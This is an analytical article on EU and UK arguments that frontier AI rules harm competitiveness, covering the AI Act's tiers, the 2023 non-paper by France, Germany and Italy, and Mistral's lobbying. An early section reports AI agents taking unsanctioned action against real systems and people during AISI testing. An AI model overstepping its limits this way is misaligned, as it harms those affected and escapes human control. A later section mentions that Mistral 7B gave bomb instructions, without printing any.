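# Competitiveness arguments against frontier AI rules in Europe and the United Kingdom

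## Frontier models, the rules proposed for them, and where Europe and Britain stand

A competitiveness argument against frontier AI rules is a claim that a country should drop, weaken or delay binding duties on the developers of the most capable AI models because those duties would harm its own economy or firms. Governments and companies in the European Union and the United Kingdom have made such arguments since 2023. The leading developers are American and Chinese, so Europeans mostly debate rules for models developed elsewhere. The EU nevertheless adopted such rules in its AI Act of 2024, but Britain has not.

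A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. "General-purpose" means that a single model can write, translate, program and answer questions, and that other companies can build their own products on it. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes generality from capability, since a model can handle a wide range of tasks and still lag far behind the best. Which models count as frontier also changes as better ones are released. Legislators who want to single out frontier models therefore need a measurable proxy for "most capable", and much of the dispute over scope is about which proxy to use.

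### Why put duties on the developer

The European Commission's first proposal for the AI Act, in April 2021, regulated uses of AI, not the underlying models. *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters* (Uuk, 2026) illustrates this with software that screens job applicants, which would have faced strict obligations, and a spam filter, which would not. The Act keeps this scheme. The Commission's *AI Act* overview lists nine banned practices, including social scoring, and a class of high-risk uses that includes exam scoring, CV sorting and credit scoring.

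The case for a second set of duties, on the company that trains the model, starts from the fact that training determines a model's dangerous abilities, and every product that runs on the model inherits them. Schwab and colleagues use the example of sexual imagery of children. The developer's choice of training data and safety tuning determines whether a model can produce it, while the material may turn up in any country the model reaches. A bank that licenses the model for customer service sees only its own application and cannot know whether the same model could help someone make a biological weapon.

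Troubling events can also happen without a customer involved. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests frontier models, published an account of AI agents that took unsanctioned action against real systems and people during capability testing. Schwab and colleagues report that AISI recorded nineteen such events across ten evaluation runs. A rule about hiring software or credit scoring would not cover any of them.

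The policy analyst Anton Leicht raises a serious objection. According to Schwab and colleagues, he thinks that countries without a frontier developer have little power over how others build models, and would do better to govern how people deploy them. He may well be right about power, but the reason for wanting duties on developers remains, since a rule on deployment cannot undo what training has already settled.

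### The AI Act's two tiers

The Act's rules for models date from the negotiations that closed in December 2023, after a dispute over whether to exempt them altogether. Its legal term is "general-purpose AI model". According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission's guidelines give a rough test, which a model meets if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Developers typically use that much computation to train a model with a billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. The threshold is low enough to include many models that nobody would call frontier.

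The duties fall on the provider, meaning the company that develops the model, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name. They apply wherever the company is based. A business that adapts someone else's model becomes a provider only if the adaptation uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original. Most European companies that work with AI models adapt existing ones with far less computation than that, so the provider duties don't apply to them.

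Every provider has four duties, which the European Commission's *Article 53* page sets out:

- keep technical documentation of the model's training, testing and evaluation, and hand it on request to the AI Office (the Commission body that supervises model providers) or to national authorities;
- give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits;
- maintain a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which includes respecting the wishes of rights holders who have opted out of data mining;
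- publish a summary of the content used for training.

A provider from outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it.

Providers of systemic-risk models, the Act's upper tier, have four more duties. They must evaluate the model by standardised methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. They must also assess and mitigate Union-wide risks, report serious incidents to the AI Office, and protect the model and the hardware it runs on against theft and misuse. Arguments about frontier rules are usually about these duties.

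A model is in the upper tier if it has "high impact capabilities", which the Commission explains as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Because capability is hard to measure, the law uses training computation as a proxy. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, the law presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations in total. That much computation would take about 317 years on one chip performing 10^15 operations a second, or less than twelve days on ten thousand such chips.

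A provider whose model meets the threshold, or will meet it, must notify the Commission within two weeks. In the notification, the provider can challenge the presumption by arguing that the model does not match the most advanced ones. If the Commission agrees, the extra duties stop applying on the day the provider learns of the decision. If it disagrees, they apply from the moment the model met the threshold. The Commission can also place a model in the upper tier on its own initiative, regardless of how much computation was used to train it, and it must revise the threshold when technical progress makes that necessary.

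California's Senate Bill 53, a 2025 law on frontier developers, sets its threshold at 10^26 operations, ten times the European figure. Schwab and colleagues estimate that the models of Mistral, the French company that comes closest to being a European frontier developer, fall below the Californian threshold. A model between the two thresholds would face safety duties in the EU that it would not face in California. Opponents of the Act are right that its upper tier reaches below the present frontier, into the range where a European developer may be training.

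Open-source developers are exempt from some of the duties. If a company releases a model under a free licence that lets anyone use, modify and distribute it, and publishes the parameters, it need not prepare either set of documentation, and a foreign company need not appoint a representative. It must still have a copyright policy and a training summary. In the upper tier, open models carry the same duties as closed ones.

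Mistral (2026) released the final version of Mistral Large 4 on 5 November 2026. The model has open weights (its parameters are free to download) and 1.05 trillion parameters, of which 52 billion are active at any one time. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per active parameter for each token (a word or a piece of one). A model of this size would therefore exceed the limit of 10^25 operations if it were trained on more than about 32 trillion tokens. A suitable licence would exempt Mistral from the documentation if the model were below the limit, but openness would not bring any exemption above it.

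The Act leaves the detail to a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025 and drafted with the help of nearly a thousand participants. Its chapters on transparency and copyright apply to all providers, while its chapter on safety and security applies only to those with the most advanced models. According to the European Commission, companies that sign get less paperwork and more legal certainty. Those that decline must still meet the Act's duties and show the Commission that they have another adequate way of doing so. Uuk, of the Future of Life Institute, which pressed for rules on general-purpose models from 2021, counts more than twenty signatories, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Meta refused to sign, and Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety chapter.

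According to the European Commission's *Article 101* page, the maximum fine is 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million maximum applies to any company with a turnover below €500 million, so a small developer's maximum fine can far exceed 3% of its turnover, although the Commission must keep fines proportionate. The duties have applied since 2 August 2025. The Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later, as Euronews reported that day in *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026). Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

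Britain has no equivalent law, though AISI tests frontier models. Schwab and colleagues searched the rules of twenty jurisdictions, including the United Kingdom, up to 30 July 2026, and found no binding duty outside the EU for developers to evaluate their models.

### How far behind Europe is

Artificial Analysis, a company that runs its own tests of AI models, publishes an Intelligence Index on which higher scores are better. Version 5 combines nine evaluations in knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge, and weights the four fields equally. On version 5.0.2, as of 2 December 2026, Mistral Large 4 scored 26 in its strongest setting, according to Artificial Analysis' *Mistral* page. The earlier Mistral Medium 3.5 scored 5, so the new model was a large advance by Mistral's own standards.

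Any comparison with American models has to use a single version of the index. Raschka (2026), who keeps a public catalogue of model designs, warns that differences between versions may reflect changes to the tests as well as any changes in the models.

Even a cheap American model appears to be ahead of Mistral's best. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Meta's Muse Ember a score of 36, level with a model from Claude Haiku, Anthropic's low-cost line, and described it as the cheapest model with that score. If the score is from version 5 of the index, Muse Ember is ten points above the best model Mistral sells, and the leading American models are presumably further ahead. The index may disadvantage a European company because its tasks are mostly in English and it does not fully assess other languages. That could explain some of the gap but is unlikely to explain most of it, since Mistral's estimated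 training computation also falls below California's threshold for frontier models.

### Google DeepMind and the British case

Britain's position is odder than France's because Google DeepMind, which develops the Gemini models, has its headquarters in London but belongs to Alphabet, Google's parent company in California. DeepMind began as a London start-up in 2010. Google bought it in 2014 and merged it with another of its research groups in 2023 to form Google DeepMind.

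Schwab and colleagues nevertheless count the United Kingdom among the "AI middle-powers", their term for jurisdictions that are influential in AI but where no locally headquartered developer has trained a frontier model. Their two borderline cases are France, because of Mistral, and Canada, because of Cohere. Britain fits the category only if Gemini's developer is taken to be Google as a whole rather than its London laboratory. Most writers on the subject assume this because Alphabet, which answers to American law, decides how much computation a model gets, where it is trained and when the public may use it. The Code of Practice follows the same convention, with Google as the signatory.

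The convention obscures Britain's power over Google DeepMind. Schwab and colleagues describe middle powers as governing models from companies that they can neither license nor tax. That description fits Britain poorly, because Google DeepMind is in London and Parliament can legislate for people and premises on British soil. Germany, for example, has no such power over any frontier laboratory, but Britain also has more to lose if Google moves the work elsewhere.

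### Five arguments under one name

People who oppose frontier AI rules on grounds of competitiveness may have any of five different worries. Some want to protect a national champion, a domestic company such as Mistral that the government backs as its entrant in a strategic industry, from costs that larger rivals can absorb more easily. Others fear that rules will slow the spread of AI through the economy and leave ordinary businesses less productive than their competitors abroad. A third worry is that developers and builders of data centres may invest in countries with looser rules instead. A fourth is that rules which fall mainly on American companies will lead Washington to retaliate over trade or end cooperation. The fifth is that a country which burdens its own developers will come to depend on foreign models that a foreign company or government can withdraw.

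Evidence for one of these arguments may not support another. Proof that the AI Act seriously harms Mistral would support the argument about champions, but it would not show whether a German machine-tool maker that buys its AI from OpenAI loses anything. Two of the arguments also conflict. A government that keeps its rules close to Washington's to secure access to American models accepts the dependence that others want to escape.

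Any of the five can also be made as a race argument, the narrower claim that a rule would make a country fall behind rivals that do not adopt it. This version comes most naturally to people who talk about champions or dependence, because both ideas assume that the country has an entrant in the race.

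## The 2023 proposal by France, Germany and Italy to spare foundation models

In November 2023, as talks on the AI Act neared their end, France, Germany and Italy tried to keep foundation models out of its binding rules. Negotiators used "foundation model" to mean a broadly trained model on which many applications are built, such as GPT-4, the model then behind ChatGPT. The three governments failed, though negotiators adopted several of their ideas.

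### From Parliament's draft to the November walkout

An EU law needs the consent of the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the governments of the member states. Negotiators for the two institutions settle their differences in closed meetings with the Commission, called trilogues. Spain held the Council's rotating presidency in late 2023, so it spoke for the governments.

The Commission's 2021 proposal contained no duties for models. According to a chronology of the dispute by the law firm Taylor Wessing (2023), the governments in the Council added the first ones while France held the presidency. These applied to general-purpose AI that might serve high-risk uses. The Czech presidency then proposed stricter obligations.

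Parliament went further in June 2023. Its version was the first to contain the term "foundation model", and it put duties on all such models, whatever their use. *Renoncer à un encadrement juridique ambitieux de l'intelligence artificielle* (Bengio, Chatila and Miailhe, 2023) summarised these duties as managing and reducing risks, documenting models for the companies that build on them, and letting independent experts test the models before release and regularly afterwards.

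At a trilogue on 24 October, the negotiators moved towards a tiered approach, with stricter duties only for the most powerful models. Most of the companies affected would have been from outside Europe. Spain put the idea into a draft on 5 November, under which all developers would have to document what their models could and could not do and show that they complied with copyright law. Developers of the most powerful models would also have to register them in a public database, assess systemic risks and undergo audits. The Council wanted the Commission to define "most powerful" within 18 months of the Act's entry into force, while Parliament wanted the criteria in the Act itself.

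Tiered rules could also be defended on competition grounds because they spare smaller developers. *Adapting the European Union AI Act to deal with generative artificial intelligence*, from the Brussels think tank Bruegel, pointed to the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, which already places much heavier duties on very large platforms than on others. Bruegel doubted that European companies could catch up with the leading developers even without new rules.

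On 9 November, in a technical committee of the Council, France, Germany and Italy objected to any rules for foundation models. Table.Media's *AI Act: negotiations in technical trilogue canceled* (2023) reported that Parliament's negotiators walked out of a meeting the next day because the Spanish presidency no longer had a clear mandate. Kai Zenner, an adviser to the German MEP Axel Voss, said that when he left the room he gave the Act at most a 10% chance. Within a week he was back to 50%, according to IAPP's *After unexpected roadblock, AI Act negotiations move forward under pressure*.

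The three governments were in a strong bargaining position because they needed only one ally to block the law in the Council. Under the Council's voting rules, four governments can block a law if they represent more than 35% of the EU's population, and France, Germany and Italy represent nearly half. But Parliament could also block the law, and the European elections in June 2024 left everyone short of time.

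### What the joint paper proposed

The governments of Italy, France and Germany circulated their proposal on 18 November as a "non-paper", the EU's name for an informal document with no legal standing. In *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023), they welcomed the Act as a whole but wanted it to regulate only applications, arguing that the risks lie "in the application of AI systems rather than in the technology itself". Meyer (2023) explained in *Europe's quest to lead in AI regulation is in serious doubt* that the Act would then have covered ChatGPT, the application, but not GPT-4, the model that powered it.

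The premise is weak for frontier models, whose dangerous abilities come from training, but stronger for harms such as unfair hiring, which depend on what a customer does with a model.

For foundation models, the governments wanted "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". The codes could follow principles from the G7's Hiroshima process. Every developer would have to publish a model card, a document describing how a model works, its capabilities and its limits. The governments suggested that the card could include the number of parameters, the intended uses, and the results of bias studies and red-teaming (adversarial testing). A European governance body could help write guidelines and check the cards. There would be no sanctions at first.

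The governments also rejected tiered rules, even though these would have put most of the burden on American rivals. According to Euronews' *EU AI Act* (2023), they did so because customers might trust smaller European providers less if only the large ones had to follow the rules. They may also have hoped that their own companies would one day be large enough for the upper tier, although they did not write this.

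France, Germany and Italy argued for lighter rules partly because they wanted European companies to emerge in what they called "the global race of AI". They also warned of administrative burdens that would hinder innovation. But their paper contains no estimate of what Parliament's duties or the Spanish draft would have cost a European developer.

### How self-regulation could be mandatory

Bareis (2023), in *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act*, asked how a rule can be mandatory if nothing enforces it. Under the governments' proposal, the law would require every developer to have a model card, but the card's content would follow the developers' own best practices.

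The proposal initially relied on publicity rather than fines to enforce the code. Companies could report a developer's breach to the governance body, which would make suspected violations public. Sanctions could be introduced only after an observation period, and only if developers had repeatedly breached the transparency requirements without correcting the breaches. Even then, the authorities would first have to analyse the failures and assess the impact of any sanctions. On this wording, a developer that honestly disclosed poor safeguards would have faced little risk of sanctions.

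It's also unclear whether a company could stay outside the code. Euronews, which carried a Reuters report on the paper, described the commitments as voluntary but binding on those who sign up. That fits a code of conduct, but not the statement that developers "would have to" define model cards. The card was probably meant to be compulsory and much of the rest voluntary.

Bareis called the plan a declaration of lofty principles with no external check. That was too harsh, since the governance body could have checked the model cards. But he was right that a developer could have ignored the code for some time without penalty.

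### What each government wanted

The proposal followed a meeting of the three countries' economy ministers in Rome on 30 October. Robert Habeck of Germany, Bruno Le Maire of France and Adolfo Urso of Italy called for an Act "without unnecessary bureaucracy" and for AI to be at the core of the EU's industrial policy, according to The Peninsula's *Italy, France, Germany back 'innovation-friendly' approach to AI* (2023). Le Maire complained that the United States had invested €50 billion in AI in the previous year, compared with €10 billion in China and €5 billion in the EU.

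In France, the argument was mostly about falling behind. President Emmanuel Macron told a start-up event on 17 November that regulation should be "controlled, not punitive" and should cover uses rather than technologies, as Manila Bulletin's *France's Macron warns against 'punitive' AI regulation* (2023) reported. He was blunter in Toulouse on 11 December, three days after negotiators reached a deal. "We are very far from the Chinese and the Americans," he said, according to Brussels Signal's *EU's AI regulation framework 'not a good idea', Macron says* (2023), and he warned that Europe might end up regulating things it no longer produced or invented. He pointed out that Britain would not have these rules, and said the EU would have to revisit them if it lost leaders or pioneers as a result. French media took the speech partly as an attack on Thierry Breton, the French commissioner who had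 championed the Act and had often quarrelled with Macron.

French ministers also worried that Europe would come to depend on powerful private interests. In the Assemblée nationale, the government ruled out leaving the technology to them and promised tools rooted in French language and culture. Yet in February 2024 Le Maire opened an AI hub in Paris with Google. In his speech there, *Discours de Bruno Le Maire à l'occasion de l'ouverture du Hub IA* (Le Maire, 2024), he complained that Europe tends to regulate before it innovates, but he also said that working with Google gave France a chance to lead in Europe. France therefore wanted both a national champion and investment from the companies that champion was supposed to compete with.

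German ministers put more weight on the principle of regulating applications. Volker Wissing, the digital minister, told Reuters that this was necessary "if we want to play in the top AI league worldwide". Franziska Brantner, a state secretary in the economics ministry, spoke of balancing seizing opportunities with limiting risks in an area the law had not yet defined. Meta.mk's *Europeans to join forces to compete against US and China on AI* quoted Habeck's call in Rome for "strategic coordination" in the face of international competition. Two developers of foundation models, Aleph Alpha in Germany and Mistral in France, stood to benefit, and both had lobbied their governments.

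The joint paper also helped to settle an argument inside the German coalition. According to a Bundestag motion by the opposition CDU/CSU, ministers disagreed on every aspect of AI policy, and this greatly weakened Germany's influence in Brussels. An opposition party has reason to exaggerate, but Germany had indeed attached a reservation to its approval of the Council's text in December 2022, which the motion cited. In *Berlin, Paris und Rom einig über KI-Regulierung in der EU*, Brantner called the joint paper an important step for the coalition as well as for the EU.

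Italy's reasons had more to do with industry as a whole. Unlike his French and German counterparts, Urso had no well-known national developer to defend. He spoke of "a new technological revolution" and wanted the EU to work on it "hand-in-hand with industry", according to Decode39's *Italy strengthens AI efforts with France and Germany*. He called the Rome meeting a meaningful message to Brussels and planned to continue the discussion in the G7, which Italy would chair in 2024. IAPP's account of the November walkout names only France and Germany as leaders of the resistance, which suggests that Italy's votes mattered more than its arguments.

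### The reply that the duties would move downstream

The most common objection at the time was that the exemption would shift the burden to European companies that build on other people's models. The German AI Association (2023) explained most carefully how this would happen, in a statement that partly supported the three governments.

A small company that uses a foundation model in an application the Act classes as high-risk must meet the Act's requirements for that application. If the developer does not document what the model can do, the company has to compensate for the missing information, which is costly and may be impossible, and it carries a legal risk it cannot manage. Some companies will therefore not adopt AI, and others will buy from a developer rich enough to promise to cover their legal losses. That would favour the largest providers, so Mistral and Aleph Alpha could lose customers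 because of the exemption.

The association represented more than 400 companies, some of which developed foundation models while many others used them. It agreed with the governments that the Act should focus on applications, and it opposed tiers based on training computation as impractical and inflexible. But it also wanted the law to set out a clear list of minimum requirements for developers, including the information they must give their customers.

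The European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *Tiered based regulation of AI foundation models to support SME innovation* proposed basing the rules on the developer's size instead. The alliance, which claimed to represent more than 45,000 small and medium-sized businesses, was willing to exempt start-ups and medium-sized developers. It wanted rules for the large, dominant providers because they would otherwise leave compliance to their customers. According to Silicon Republic's *European SMEs raise issue with potential AI Act changes*, it asked for outside assessors to check that these providers followed the rules.

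Fourteen specialists, including Bengio and his co-authors, made the same point about fairness in *Le Monde*. They feared that European manufacturers of aircraft, cars and medical technology, which built their success on mastering the safety of critical functions, would have to answer alone for the faults of a model they had not designed. They also questioned the models' reliability, writing that even the designers do not know precisely how foundation models work. They argued too that compliance would serve as a label of trust and so help the new European developers.

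This last argument is close to the one the three governments had made against tiers. Both sides thought customers would prefer a developer subject to the rules, but neither offered evidence that customers choose models this way.

The downstream objection is convincing on documentation. A published model card would have helped, but a small company could not have relied on it if the supplier could decide what to include. Bareis went too far when he wrote that the proposal would shift all compliance and liability costs downstream, since companies with high-risk applications had their own duties under every version of the Act.

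The downstream objection gives much less support to the stricter duties for the most powerful models. A company that makes software for sorting job applications needs to know how accurate the underlying model is, but it gains little when the developer protects the model against theft or tests whether it could help someone build a weapon, because those duties exist to protect the public. The German AI Association could therefore accept the objection in full and still reject the stricter duties.

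On 26 November, the philosopher Luciano Floridi and others defended Parliament's rules in an open letter to Macron, the Italian prime minister Giorgia Meloni and the German chancellor Olaf Scholz. AI4People's *The AI Act and the defense of the public good* (2023), which introduced the letter, dismissed self-regulation as "NON-regulation" and accused the three governments of serving non-European interests. The exemption would also have benefited European developers such as Mistral and Aleph Alpha, but it did extend to American ones. Davies (2023), in *The new EU AI Act is under threat from lobbyists*, reported a YouGov poll in France, Germany, Italy and Spain, commissioned by the campaign group Control AI. More than 80% of respondents wanted the companies that create AI models to be legally liable for damage.

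### The reaction in Parliament

An unnamed parliamentary official called the joint paper "a declaration of war", according to Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for 'mandatory self-regulation' for foundation models* (2023). Voss, a German Christian Democrat, said that Parliament could not accept it. He argued that even minimum standards for self-regulation would have to cover transparency, cybersecurity and information for customers, which was exactly what Parliament was asking for. He was in effect asking why the governments would not require these things by law if they wanted developers to do them.

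Brando Benifei, an Italian Social Democrat and one of Parliament's two lead negotiators, had already said that the negotiators might leave the details to a future European AI body and later implementing rules, though he did not want this, Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI* reported on 15 November. His colleague Dragoș Tudorache called foundation models the "most difficult" issue in the talks and said that Parliament wanted to avoid regulating them too much or too little.

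### The December agreement

The Commission offered a compromise on 19 November, a day after the joint paper. According to Taylor Wessing, it kept the tiers but replaced the term "foundation model" with "general-purpose AI model". It also borrowed from the three governments by requiring model cards and providing for non-binding codes of practice. Training computation would be the first measure of systemic risk. The text did not mention sanctions.

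Spain was also willing to compromise. IAPP's *Countries offer conflicting resolutions on EU AI Act negotiations snag* (2023) reported that Carme Artigas, Spain's state secretary for AI, said negotiators should be open to changes as long as they kept the transparency requirements. The final trilogue opened on 6 December, and the negotiators had provisional terms for general-purpose models by early the next morning. Disagreement over police use of AI then delayed the deal until 8 December.

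On 2 February 2024 the ambassadors of all the member states, including France, Germany and Italy, approved the text unanimously. Only formal votes in Parliament and the Council remained. The final rules compare with the joint paper as follows:

| Issue | Joint paper, November 2023 | AI Act as adopted | Result for the three governments |
|---|---|---|---|
| What to regulate | Applications, not foundation models | Both applications and general-purpose models | Lost |
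| Tiers | None | Extra duties for systemic-risk models | Lost |
| Information about the model | Compulsory model cards based on industry practice | Compulsory documentation for authorities and downstream companies, with content set by law | Won in part |
| Copyright and training data | No duty | A copyright policy and a public summary of training content | Lost |
| Codes | Codes of conduct in place of binding duties | A voluntary Code of Practice for showing compliance with binding duties | Won in part |
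| Standards | European standards as a flexible tool | Codes of practice until European standards are ready | Won |
| Supervision | A governance body that could write guidelines and check model cards | The AI Office, with powers of enforcement | Won, but with a stronger body than they had proposed |
| Sanctions | None at first, perhaps later for repeated breaches | Fines, enforceable a year after the duties began | Lost, apart from the delay |

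The governments' instruments remained, but no longer as a substitute for law. The year between the duties taking effect and enforcement beginning resembles the observation period in the joint paper, except that fines followed automatically rather than depending on a record of repeated breaches.

The three governments lost the argument over tiers, but this did little immediate harm to the companies they wanted to protect. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance welcomed the December deal in *AI Act: The EU agrees on rules to support the uptake of trustworthy AI*, and estimated that the threshold probably covered only three companies at the time, all of them American. This was unlikely to last, because the threshold is a fixed amount of computation and European developers were trying to catch up. By late 2026 Mistral's largest model may well have crossed it.

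Germany presented the outcome as a success. The economics ministry (BMWK 2024) credited the government's advocacy with keeping the obligations limited and as straightforward as possible, and stressed that the Act would regulate products, not research. It listed the stricter conditions for powerful models among the milestones of the talks, although Germany had opposed them ten weeks earlier. Habeck said the "balancing act" between AI's potential and its risks had succeeded.

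Macron remained dissatisfied with the Act even though France had voted for it. In February 2025 he told the AI Action Summit in Paris that Europe had to simplify its rules and "resynchronise with the rest of the world", according to Silicon UK's *France, EU Promise Simplified Regulation For AI Growth*. A year later, at a summit in New Delhi, he defended Europe as a "safe space" for innovation and investment and said it was "not blindly focused on regulation", according to B360's *Macron tells AI summit he's determined to 'shape rules' with allies* (2026).

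## The case made by Mistral and other European companies

In 2023, two start-ups, Mistral in Paris and Aleph Alpha in Heidelberg, led European companies' opposition to rules for foundation models. They argued that risk arises when someone uses a model, and that duties on developers hurt small companies most. Mistral, which releases many of its models openly, also wanted lighter rules for open models. Both companies warned that Europe would depend on American suppliers if it had no developers of its own.

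Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, founded the company in April 2023 with two other researchers who had worked for large American companies. Three years later, he told a parliamentary inquiry that they had expected those companies to form an oligopoly and wanted to counter it, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 42* (2026).

### Regulating the use and not the engine

Mensch compared a model to a programming language. "We don't regulate the C language because one can use it to develop malware," he wrote in a November 2023 statement that the programmer Willison (2023) reproduced on his blog. Governments ban the malware instead. Mensch saw a language model as a more convenient way to program a computer and thought nothing in its behaviour justified a new kind of law.

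The strongest point in favour of this view is that a developer often can't know what its customers will do. Cédric O, a former French minister and co-founder of Mistral, gave examples in his testimony (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 45*, 2026). A weather service may use a powerful model to study clouds, a laboratory may use it to develop medicines, and another company may use it to build a product for children. Only the last worried him. A rule based on how much computation went into the model treats all three alike, while a rule on products for children applies where the harm would occur.

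Mistral's first model, Mistral 7B, had no moderation and would give detailed instructions for making a bomb, which ChatGPT and its main competitors refused to do. "It was not a mistake," Mensch said, according to Sifted's *It is up to developers — not builders — to make AI safe* (2023). He thought it best to build a model that answers everything and then instruct it what not to answer. In his view, the company that made the application would be responsible for safety, although developers like Mistral should supply the tools.

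The bomb instructions also show where the comparison with C fails. Unlike a programming language, Mistral 7B contained knowledge of explosives and could explain them to anyone who downloaded it, before any application maker had added a safeguard. Weak security in a model can also open a back door into the products that others build on it, as Verfassungsblog (2023) pointed out. Mensch's view was easier to defend for a small model than it would be for a frontier model, because the small model's instructions probably added little to what a determined person could find elsewhere.

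### Fixed costs and open models

Much compliance work doesn't grow with sales. A developer has to write its documentation and copyright policy whether it has ten customers or ten million, so the cost takes a larger share of a small company's budget. Mistral had 22 employees when negotiators agreed on the AI Act in December 2023. Mensch later added that large American companies have far more lobbyists in Brussels, who can influence how new rules apply. In his view, rules that Europeans adopt to hold back American companies therefore end up helping those companies.

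O went further, saying that Parliament's version of the Act "de facto prohibits the emergence" of European large language models, according to AI Business' *France*. Parliament wanted to impose duties on every foundation model developer, so the argument from fixed costs applied strongly to its draft. The argument applies less to the upper tier of the final Act, because a company reaches that tier only after paying for a very large training run.

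O also objected to the upper tier. He told the Assemblée nationale that training powerful models would become easier, and that a threshold based on computation would then cover small companies. He would have accepted strict duties for risky applications, or for services with so many users that society depends on them. The concern about small companies is reasonable, although the Commission can raise the threshold. But O overstated the burden when he said developers above it must ask for authorisation, since the Act requires them to notify the Commission, not seek its authorisation.

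Mensch described giving models away as a way to decentralise the market and displace established companies. He said open models also earn customers' trust, because customers can examine them, change them and run them wherever they like. Those customers depend less on what the developer tells them, so there is a good case for requiring less paperwork from the developer. The case for less safety testing is weaker, because a developer can't recall an open model once other people have copied it. The final Act also distinguishes between paperwork and safety testing for open models.

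Mistral's commitment to openness had limits. In July 2023 it planned to publish its training data as well as its models and to comply fully with the coming Act, according to The Irish Times' *Will regulation help or hinder AI innovation in Europe?* (2023). After the December deal, however, Mensch said the Act should not force Mistral to disclose business secrets.

### Dependence on American suppliers

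The argument about dependence on American providers was also a sales pitch for Mistral. In October 2023 Mensch told an audience of start-ups that many European companies would not want to rely on those providers, and that Mistral was willing to exploit this.

The case reached a wider group of companies through an open letter in the summer of 2023, which Cédric O started with René Obermann, the chairman of Airbus, and the investor Jeannette zu Fürstenberg. About 150 companies warned that the AI Act "would jeopardise Europe's competitiveness and technological sovereignty". The signatories of the *Open Letter EU AI Act* include the heads of the hotel group Accor and the energy company E.ON, which buy AI rather than develop frontier models. Two leaders of the German AI Association also signed, and the association later asked for minimum legal duties on developers. Signing the letter therefore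 did not always mean supporting an exemption for foundation models.

By 2026 Mensch was presenting the point as an argument about trade. He told the Assemblée nationale that Mistral spends the equivalent of 10% of its payroll on AI, and that he expected all of Europe to do the same within three or four years, at a cost of about €1 trillion. If Europe imported that AI, he argued, the money would pay for research elsewhere, and a foreign supplier could cut off access for armies and essential services. He also argued that a continent has nothing to bargain with unless it makes and exports some digital services.

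The trillion figure is a seller's forecast, extrapolated from an AI company that Mensch said adopts the technology faster than others. The point about bargaining power doesn't rely on that figure. But dependence is a reason to loosen model rules only if those rules are keeping European developers small, and O told the same inquiry that those developers' first problem was money.

### Who met whom

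Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), a group that campaigns to reduce corporate influence on the EU, gives the most detailed account of the lobbying. Mistral met Roberto Viola, the head of the Commission department responsible for digital policy, little more than two months after it was founded. Macron also invited Mistral and another AI start-up, Dust, to dinner at the Élysée. Dust's founder, Stanislas Polu, wrote afterwards that he had said something one week and seen the state "make an announcement based on that the next week". His remark is unusually direct evidence of influence, though he did not say which announcement he meant.

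The French state also had a financial interest in Mistral. Its investment bank, Bpifrance, invested twice in 2023 without disclosing the amounts, according to Electron Libre's *The BPI’s Opaque Dual Investment in Mistral AI*.

O's ties to both Mistral and the French government troubled critics most. He was France's minister for digital affairs until May 2022 and joined Mistral as a co-founder and adviser on public affairs less than a year later. He also sat with Mensch on the government's advisory committee on generative AI, as did representatives of Google and Meta. Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory wrote in Social Europe's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act* that O ran the company's EU relations from a new office in Brussels and played a key role in turning the French government against rules for AI models.

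According to the Observatory, France's transparency authority had forbidden O to lobby his former colleagues in government or to own shares in technology companies. The group also cited reports that his shares in Mistral had earned him €23 million. It mentioned criticism from French senators, but no finding that he had broken these restrictions. When introducing O at the 2026 inquiry, the chairman, Philippe Latombe, said he held Mistral shares through his consulting firm, Nopeunteo, and had advised Mistral on public affairs until February 2024. O did not dispute this.

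He denied that he had changed his mind. As a minister in 2022 he had said "we need more regulation" of AI, even if that meant a different framework from America's. He told the inquiry that his positions had not moved "one iota", and that the provisions he opposed entered the Act only in September 2023. September is too late, because Parliament had adopted duties for foundation models in June and his open letter followed soon after. His broader defence is more plausible, because a person can favour strict rules on uses and oppose rules on models. In 2026 he even regretted the delay to the Act's high-risk duties, although they would burden his new company, which sells educational AI to parents.

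In Germany, Aleph Alpha met ministers and state secretaries, including Chancellor Scholz, Habeck and Wissing, 12 times between June and November 2023. Its founder, Jonas Andrulis, met the whole cabinet at its August retreat in Meseberg. Lobbying papers obtained by the German group LobbyControl contain the demand that the law regulate only the application of models, a position the government later adopted. The economics ministry had its own reasons to listen. An internal memo from April 2023 recommended making the ministry "visible" in AI because of the wide media coverage.

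While the 2023 talks were still under way, Corporate Europe Observatory's Vranken also reported that 86% of senior Commission officials' meetings on AI that year had been with industry, as had 66% of those held by members of Parliament. The group later put the Commission's share for 2023 at 78%. These figures include all companies regardless of what they asked for, so one that wanted strict duties on developers would count as industry just as Mistral did.

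The Observatory concluded that Mistral and Aleph Alpha had "tipped the scales". The two companies helped to shape the joint paper by France, Germany and Italy, which repeated their central argument. Their success was partial, because the final Act kept binding duties for models.

### The Microsoft partnership

In February 2024, a few weeks before Parliament's final vote on the Act, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft. Microsoft would invest €15 million, and Mistral would train and distribute models on Microsoft's servers. The two companies had been negotiating while Mistral was lobbying to soften the Act, according to MLex's *Mistral AI, Microsoft talks overlapped with lobbying EU AI Act*.

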